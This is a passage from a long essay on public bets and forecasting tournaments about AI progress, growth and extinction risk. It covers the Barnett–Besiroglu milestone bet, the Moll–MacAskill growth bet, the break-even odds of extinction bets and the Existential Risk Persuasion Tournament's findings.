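Gold at the olympiad was also one of seven milestones in a bet offered in April 2022 by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later studied AI trends at Epoch AI. They were answering a LessWrong post that urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The post gave a better than 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and feared it would push people to act hastily, so they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

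### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these things would happen in time:

- An AI scores above 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
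- An AI scores above 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary schools, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80 per cent of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.
- An AI wins gold at the olympiad, by Christiano's criteria.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, at close to human speed and without breaking any.
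- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 for 1 January 2030. A LessWrong user called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500, so he could expect a profit only if the chance of two or more milestones being met by 2030 was above 75 per cent. Barnett said he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he made it because he needed only a better than 25 per cent chance of winning to expect a profit.

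"No more than one of seven" is a hard condition to satisfy. Suppose that the milestones were independent and that each had the same probability p of happening by 2026. Then

P(at most one) = (1 − p)^7 + 7p(1 − p)^6,

which is about 50 per cent when p is 23 per cent. Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost money on average if each milestone had even a one in four chance. Correlation between the milestones would have helped them. If all seven had stood or fallen together, 23 per cent each would have given them a 77 per cent chance of winning.

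One reader objected that the bet didn't contradict the post, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance could give the weaker milestones, say, 45 per cent, and should then refuse an even bet on them. Barnett answered that all seven milestones would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for something a few steps short of one. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and AI still struggled with mathematical word problems. The post's author, who had by then retracted it, could imagine this happening if an AI became extremely good at writing software, and so at improving itself, without getting much better at the video understanding and physical control needed for driving and dishwashing.

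The reader was right about the logic, and the author's reply suggests that two of the seven milestones weren't cruxes for him at all.

### Why Barnett conceded

In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model scored about 50 per cent on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9 per cent. Barnett downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. He had previously relied on other people's descriptions of their difficulty, and now found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. He also noticed that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50 per cent for the 2026 bet and 25 per cent for the 2030 bet, the break-even probability for each.

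By November 2022, Barnett expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He didn't think he had strictly lost yet, because although GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, he doubted that it had passed 80 per cent in all 57 subjects. Helm-Burger accepted the money, promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research, and reserved the right to give it back if the world turned out unexpectedly well. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

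Barnett wrote on the Manifold market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he lost because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Simply extending past trends would have shown that he was going to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

His longer retrospective goes through the seven. Scores on MMLU were on course to pass 90 per cent within a few years, and random guessing already earns 25. The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, and he calculated that another three and a half years of this would be enough. That is seven doublings, or a factor of 128, which at constant prices would raise the cost of training a model from $8 million to $1 billion. DeepMind had shown that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Christiano might have exaggerated how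 hard an olympiad gold is. Most drivers cover more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so a car that made one major mistake in that distance wouldn't be especially good. Barnett still thought he had been right about the dishes.

A reader thought Barnett was being too harsh about MMLU, because ordinary people score only about 35 per cent on it. But the main lesson seems to be that the trend in scores was visible whatever the test measured. Barnett and Besiroglu had bet against several trend lines at once without plotting them, and few of their opponents had plotted them either. Barnett was surprised that so few people took the offer, and another reader wondered whether the many LessWrong members with short timelines really believed what they said. The terms may also have put people off. Helm-Burger's side could win only $500 on a $1,500 stake after almost eight years, a return of about 3.8 per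 cent a year on money set aside for the bet.

A later commenter observed that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but not the "two 'real world' components", the dishwashing robot and Tesla's error rate. The Tesla milestone also depends on the company publishing suitable figures, so it could stay unmet even if the cars were good enough. Still, this outcome is closer to the future imagined in the post than to Barnett's expectation that the milestones would be met together.

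### What the two men believed afterwards

One reader told Barnett that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, since the bet had failed to refute it. Barnett rightly disagreed. By his own account, the trends suggested he would lose whether or not dangerous AI was near. Suppose a believer in short timelines had put the chance of two or more milestones being met by 2026 at 95 per cent, and a careful sceptic who had plotted the trends had put it at 80 per cent. The result would then favour the believer by only log₂(0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 0.25 bits.

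In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2070 to 2047, with the single most likely year around 2035. He was predicting the first year in which world output grows by more than 30 per cent, or something of similar importance happens. ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason through long chains of steps more easily than he had thought, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years instead of twenty. He also moved his date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025.

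Barnett then began to bet on fast progress. ChatGPT had earned a D on one of Bryan Caplan's economics exams, and *AI Bet!* describes a wager between Caplan and Barnett on how AI will do on six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Caplan had a perfect record in public bets, but he has since written that Barnett seems likely to win.

Besiroglu's view moved less. In 2025 his colleague Ege Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu said perhaps five years sooner. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained one major new ability for roughly every thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought it still lacked several, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, and that the world economy might be able to afford only three or four more tenfold increases. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares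 researchers' published forecasts and names him as an exception to the general move towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025.

Neither man came to share the concerned side's view of the danger. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. So Barnett learned a good deal from the bet about how soon AI would improve, but apparently nothing about whether it would kill anyone, which none of the seven milestones measured.

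### Fifteen per cent growth in one year

Benchmarks turned out to be a poor guide to the economy, which was what Barnett cared about. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30 per cent in a single year.

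Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on growth in 2022, but no bet resulted. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's $5,000 bet on dramatic economic change by the end of 2044, in which Caplan decides whether the change has plausibly happened. In 2023 Barnett bet Caplan and Ted Sanders that world output would rise more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in some year before 2043.

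The largest growth bet dates from August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X, where he and William MacAskill worked out most of the terms in two days. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, the side that expects fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 20 per cent (60/300).

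*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the summary of the terms, sets out the condition. Let G(Q) be American real GDP per person in quarter Q, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports it. MacAskill's side wins if, for some quarter up to the end of 2033,

G(Q) ≥ 1.15 × (the highest G in any quarter up to Q − 4).

Comparing output per person with its previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 84 in a recession and rose to 98 a year later, it would have grown by almost 17 per cent but would still be below its old peak. At the ordinary rate of about 2 per cent a year, output per person takes seven years to grow by 15 per cent.

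The bettors also agreed to count only humans as people, even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population. The bet pays out as soon as a qualifying figure appears, so a winner in 2030 doesn't have to wait until 2034. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate. All the sums rise with consumer prices, and nobody has put money in escrow. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

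### What the 20 per cent leaves out

The odds suggest that MacAskill puts the probability of explosive growth above 20 per cent and Moll puts it below, provided a dollar is worth as much to them in a boom as in a normal year. If a boom would make both men so much richer that a dollar was worth half as much to them, MacAskill's possible gain of $40,000 would be worth only $20,000 to him. Against a possible loss of $10,000, he would break even at 10 / (10 + 20) = 33 per cent. Moll's possible loss would shrink in the same way, so he should accept the bet at any probability below 33 per cent. The bet would then suggest that their estimates lie on either side of 33 per cent rather than 20.

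Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that he and Barnett dealt with part of this problem by staking shares. If Barnett is right about growth, $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043, but $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in 2023 should have grown along with the economy. Adjusting for consumer prices, as Moll and MacAskill do, protects the winner against inflation, but the winnings would still matter less if everyone else became rich. Caplan and Barnett's odds also imply a probability of 20 per cent.

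The threshold matters more, because a win for Moll's side would rule out little except the most dramatic forecasts, whereas a loss would seriously undermine his view. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely. Growth of 12 per cent would make this look badly wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three scenarios up to 2030, and growth reached 15 per cent only in the one they call extreme, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. That figure is for total output. If the population grew by 0.5 per cent in the same year, output per person would rise by 14.4 per cent, just short of the threshold.

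Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they argue that explosive economic growth needs several further conditions to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what AI produces, rather than on things that still depend on human contact or scarce materials. They also point out that most people would already consider a doubling of output in 15 years a huge change, though it requires growth of only 4.7 per cent a year.

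Besiroglu had argued about these bottlenecks with the economist Matt Clancy in spring 2023. In *The Great Inflection?*, they ask whether growth would run at ten or more times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI could do the vast majority of human tasks. Besiroglu put the probability at 65 per cent and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

Clancy used a simple model in which every invention requires a long list of tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other half, invention takes half as long. But if machines take over only 1 per cent of the tasks each year while new ideas become 1 per cent harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 per cent, much as it did through a century of automation. Explosive growth requires automation that is either far faster than this or complete.

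Besiroglu agreed with that conclusion and thought AI would meet the condition. Firms can add digital workers as fast as they can build chips. Even if AI still couldn't do a quarter of all tasks, he thought having ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling every human input. The crux between them is how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear. Because the bet ends in 2033, it tests a particularly fast version of Besiroglu's view. If explosive growth came in 2040, Besiroglu would be right about it, but MacAskill would still lose the bet.

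### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so the optimist usually pays first. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

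*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest bet of this kind, made in 2024. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn believed that AGI was zero to five years away and had roughly a 90 per cent chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet, with Caplan, who paid him $250 in exchange for $500 in 2030.

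Let k be the multiple that the pessimist repays and q the probability of extinction before the repayment date. The pessimist gets 1 now and pays k with probability 1 − q. Without interest, the bet breaks even when

1 = k(1 − q), or q = 1 − 1/k.

All three bets have k = 2, so the break-even probability is 50 per cent. Someone whose estimate is higher should want to be paid now, and someone whose estimate is lower should want to be repaid later.

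Money paid today is usually worth more than the same money later, however. If each side treats 1 today as equal to (1 + r)^T for certain after T years, where r is a yearly return after inflation, then

q = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

Grilo did this calculation for his own side. He assumed that his investments would earn 5 per cent a year for 3.67 years, so he needed €1.20 back for each euro. The bet promised him €2, so he needed 1.20 / 2 = 60 per cent of the payment to arrive on average. If he was sure that Colbourn would pay in any world that survived, he should have accepted at any extinction risk below 40 per cent. The older bet runs for 13 years, so interest affects it much more:

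| Yearly return after inflation | Break-even extinction risk, Yudkowsky–Caplan | Break-even extinction risk, Colbourn–Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% |

A value below zero means that even someone who saw no danger would gain by taking the pessimist's side of the bet. Caplan calculated that his $100 would double by 2030 anyway at a real interest rate of 5.5 per cent, and said he saw the wager mainly as a bet that rates would stay below that.

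Even these figures overstate how well the bet measures belief. Extinction would also wipe out any savings, along with every ordinary debt. An optimist who would otherwise have left the money in a fund loses it either way if the world ends, so he only has to compare the returns on the bet and the fund if the world survives. Likewise, a pessimist who can borrow from a bank only has to ask which lender is cheaper. Neither comparison depends on the probability of extinction. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in a comment on Caplan's post, asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought that without the publicity, the bet was "really just a loan".

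The bet was an expensive loan for Colbourn, because doubling the money in 3.67 years meant paying almost 21 per cent a year on top of inflation. A commenter told him he could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000 elsewhere and giving that to PauseAI. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, but the rate might rise and he would have to lock up collateral. He also expected his risky investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived. Given that expectation, he could have accepted Grilo's terms even if he had thought extinction impossible.

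### Default and other motives

The pessimist may also fail to pay. If d is the chance of default in a world that survives, the optimist needs

(1 − q)(1 − d) ≥ (1 + r)^T / k,

and for Grilo the right-hand side is 60 per cent. He expected to receive about 90 per cent of the possible benefit. With a 10 per cent chance of default, the bet would have suited anyone who put the risk of extinction below 33 per cent. His acceptance therefore can't distinguish his own estimate of one in ten million from an estimate of one in four.

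The risk of default also depends on what the bettor believes. One of Caplan's readers suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how devoted he is to his theory. A person who expects the world to end in three years has little reason to keep money for afterwards, and might think it right to spend everything on preventing the disaster. Colbourn firmly rejected this, saying that only an immoral person would ignore the disgrace of not paying, and that destroying shared trust for short-term gain was what had got the world into this mess. His motives reassured Grilo, who went ahead with the bet.

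Collateral would protect the optimist, but it removes most of what the pessimist gains. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have €10,000 less to spend before any extinction. One commenter told him he would do better to donate the money directly. Colbourn looked into using his house as security and was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. In practice, extinction bets depend on reputation, which limits them to people who trust each other and perhaps to people who already agree on a good deal. Colbourn had hoped to bet against someone who dismissed the risk entirely, but his opponent had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety.

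Both pessimists had reasons to bet that had little to do with the odds. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against Donald Trump's election and one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view of his own. Colbourn mainly wanted to show that he was serious. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that the world would get past the deadline, and €10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than €20,000 in 2028. Another commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgement about probabilities when publicity is meant to offset the expected loss, because this makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their bets.

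Caplan draws a harsher conclusion in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks people who took their own view seriously would do so. This argument is stronger against someone who is certain of doom than against Colbourn, who still saw an even chance of having to repay his debts. Caplan also assumes that pessimists want to enjoy themselves, when many would rather spend the time trying to prevent the catastrophe.

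Interest matters much less in a smaller bet. One of Caplan's readers reported that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Without interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if this has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Twenty years of 5 per cent returns would raise the figure only to 2.7 per cent, because the repayment is a hundred times the original sum. The bet also directly tests whether people could survive such a system, which is what the two sides disagree about. But they would have to agree that a superintelligence that had left everybody alive was nonaligned, and Yudkowsky might reasonably say that it wasn't.

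## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The bets on extinction involved only a few people, and interest and publicity affected the terms as much as belief did. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts, and FRI offered money to those who gave others good reasons to change theirs.

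Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters. Karger described its origins in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own risk estimates, among them a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Many people cited the table, though the estimates were only one person's. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic attempt to ask many experts and good forecasters the same questions.

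FRI spent about six months on definitions, because published warnings about AI covered everything from annoyance to human extinction. It asked mainly about *extinction*, in the ordinary sense, and *catastrophe*, which it defined as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Neither includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so the tournament's forecasts leave out part of what worries Yudkowsky and Christiano.

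### Experts, superforecasters and four stages

The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Some of FRI's later posts swap these numbers, but the tournament's paper breaks down the 80 experts by field: 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting events over a year or two, such as foreign elections and the price of gold.

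In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

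All participants forecast the chances of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and spending on the largest training runs. FRI hoped some of these would give early warning of the larger dangers.

FRI wanted explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate, so it had participants vote for the teammates who had written the most useful ones, and paid the winners cash prizes. The votes measured only whether teammates found an explanation useful, and nobody could yet know whether it had made their forecasts more accurate.

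### How to score a forecast about 2100

For the short-run questions, FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a *proper scoring rule*, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A simple rule of this kind charges a penalty of (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, where f is the forecast. Someone who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

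p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when f = p.

Paying forecasters for accuracy is little use for questions about 2100. Few people will work harder for $10 they might get in 78 years, and nobody could be paid after human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly.

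FRI therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what another group will say. For each long-run risk, participants gave their own belief and their guesses at the superforecasters' and experts' answers. Only the two guesses could earn money. Since participants couldn't see the answers they were predicting, their best approach was to ask what careful people would conclude from the evidence. The hope is that this leads to roughly the right number.

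Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid a third of the participants for accuracy and another third for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The rest had no financial incentive to be accurate. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third.

This is decent evidence for questions about next year. For questions about 2100, the method also requires the target group to be roughly right. If the superforecasters share a blind spot, a participant earns the most by accurately predicting their mistaken forecasts. Karger acknowledges that the method depends entirely on the choice of target, since people asked to guess the opinion of a random New Yorker might answer 50 per cent. FRI's headline results use the participants' own beliefs, which carried no reward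 for accuracy.

### What the two groups expected

These are the medians at the end of the tournament. For a particular cause, the experts are the specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
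| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 10 | 5.6 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the two groups were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, though, the ratios are almost the same: experts on AI and on nuclear war each put the risk from their own subject at seven or eight times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio matters to someone weighing the cost of a safety policy, who multiplies the probability by the harm, so an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in the benefit. Someone who only wants to keep the risk below 1 per cent needs to know the probability itself.

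The two groups agree about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there are millions of years of data, so the experts don't give high numbers to everything. Their disagreements are about risks with no such record.

The superforecasters disagreed with the people most worried about existential risk about pandemics as well as AI. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01 per cent, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at thirty times that from nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may have thought the world was fragile in general, or they may have expected AI to make the other dangers worse.

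The groups disagreed far less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The median expert expected in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060, "advanced" AI, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. But AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent.

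The less worried participants expected progress to slow down, alignment to be manageable, and people to avoid using dangerous systems. Some also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources reaching them. This argument is much weaker against the risk of an AI takeover that leaves some people alive.

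The superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about what transformative AI would do, and less about when it would arrive. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 0.2 per cent, and it rose to 1 per cent when they supposed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If they had become certain that it would, and the experts had stayed at 3 per cent, the gap would have narrowed by a little over a quarter.

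Even the timelines depend heavily on definitions. The same survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly, and the median superforecaster gave it only a 13 per cent chance of arriving by 2070. The group had given even odds to "advanced AI" arriving by 2060. Because the definitions differ, the two answers need not contradict each other, but quoting only one would badly misrepresent what the superforecasters expected.

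### How far the forecasts moved

In their first, private forecasts, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.5 per cent chance and the median AI expert gave it 6 per cent. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38 and 3 per cent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median moved slightly further from the experts' original figure. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

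Karger doesn't put much weight on this shift. It is statistically significant only if the participants' forecasts are treated as independent, and the participants had spent months talking to one another. He also thinks the experts might have been reacting to growing news coverage of AI safety.

Another problem is that about 51 per cent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If five experts put the risk at 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 per cent and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6 to 3 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. There is no sign that exactly this happened, and Karger thinks that those who left would not have moved much anyway. He still called attrition a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but he was more comfortable with the final medians.

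### Participants' accounts of why nobody moved

Several participants offered explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said that everybody was tired. Participants had been working for months by the time the experts met the superforecasters, and posting on the forum was optional at that stage. He thought other causes were stronger, and suspected that experts overrated the danger and superforecasters underrated it. He also wondered whether working in separate teams first had made people loyal to their side.

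Another participant had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third recalled spending 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He had a dozen teammates, most of them with anonymous usernames, and never developed a connection with any of them.

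Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. FRI had asked people to spread their attention over many of the 59 questions, while he would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was just more hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. The man probably had similar objections that they never got to.

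This is an example of successful cruxing, and it suggests that cruxing is slow. McCluskey dealt with one objection from one person, while the tournament had 169 participants and covered four kinds of disaster.

Karger read the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert would say that he had based his forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they would make no further progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had overlooked, and the forecast changed. Karger largely accepts the complaints about the format. FRI had set no minimum time for discussion and had assigned nobody to find out what a disagreement depended on. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

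Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views and felt free to do so because no outcome that could embarrass them was due for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be about the long run.

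The first of these observations is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones even if they were unbiased. Misjudging other people's opinions is better evidence because it is a real error, though a person can make that error and still be right about AI.

### Recruitment, effort and small numbers

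Some participants had a low opinion of the others. One said that he wasn't a superforecaster, though FRI had apparently counted him as one. He also said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that one teammate thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another participant had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is a logical error. Other participants had a better experience and thought the best discussions came late in the tournament.

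Karger agrees that the quality of the conversations varied, describing some as excellent and others as like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But he says that critics can always ask for more effort, and that experts and superforecasters had put more into this study than into any earlier one on the subject. FRI's use of medians also helps, because a few absurd answers hardly affect a median. But it doesn't improve the quality of the persuasion, which was half the purpose of the tournament.

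The experts were not a representative sample. FRI wrote to laboratories, think tanks and university departments, advertised online, and chose from about 500 applicants. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about AI. Karger calls it a convenience sample and says he would like to start from a well-defined population next time. He adds that selection could also have worked in the other direction, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the dangers weren't real. His main defence is that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys could have had the same selection problem.

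Critics also thought the numbers in the briefing materials had influenced the answers. FRI had given participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22 per cent, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10 per cent as the most pessimistic respectable view and hadn't wanted to go above it.

FRI's survey of the public makes this a serious worry. Several hundred people first gave medians of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. FRI then asked the same people for odds of the form "1 in X" and showed them the probabilities of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Their median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction caused by AI fell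 to 1 in 30 million.

In follow-up work, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. An FRI employee said the experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI hadn't tested either group by the time of Karger's interview in 2024. The gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent is tiny compared with the shift among the public, so even a much weaker effect could account for a good part of the gap.

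### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the world had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each deadline separately, and in September FRI published a report on who had been right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

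| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast on the olympiad question was almost the same as Christiano's in his bet with Yudkowsky. If the superforecasters had joined that bet with their 2.3 per cent, Yudkowsky's 16 per cent would have earned him log₂(0.16 / 0.023) ≈ 2.8 bits over them, nearly three times what he won from Christiano. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts later than either man.

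Scored the same way, the experts gained between 1.1 and 1.9 bits over the superforecasters on each of the four AI questions, or about 6 bits in total. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four, so the experts deserve much less credit than they would for a 6-bit lead on independent questions, which would be decisive.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

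The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters did not, however, beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The formulas were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Barnett had drawn much the same lesson from his lost bet.

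### Why accuracy doesn't settle the argument

One purpose of the tournament was to identify who forecast the next few years best and give more weight to their forecasts through 2100. But FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-run risks.

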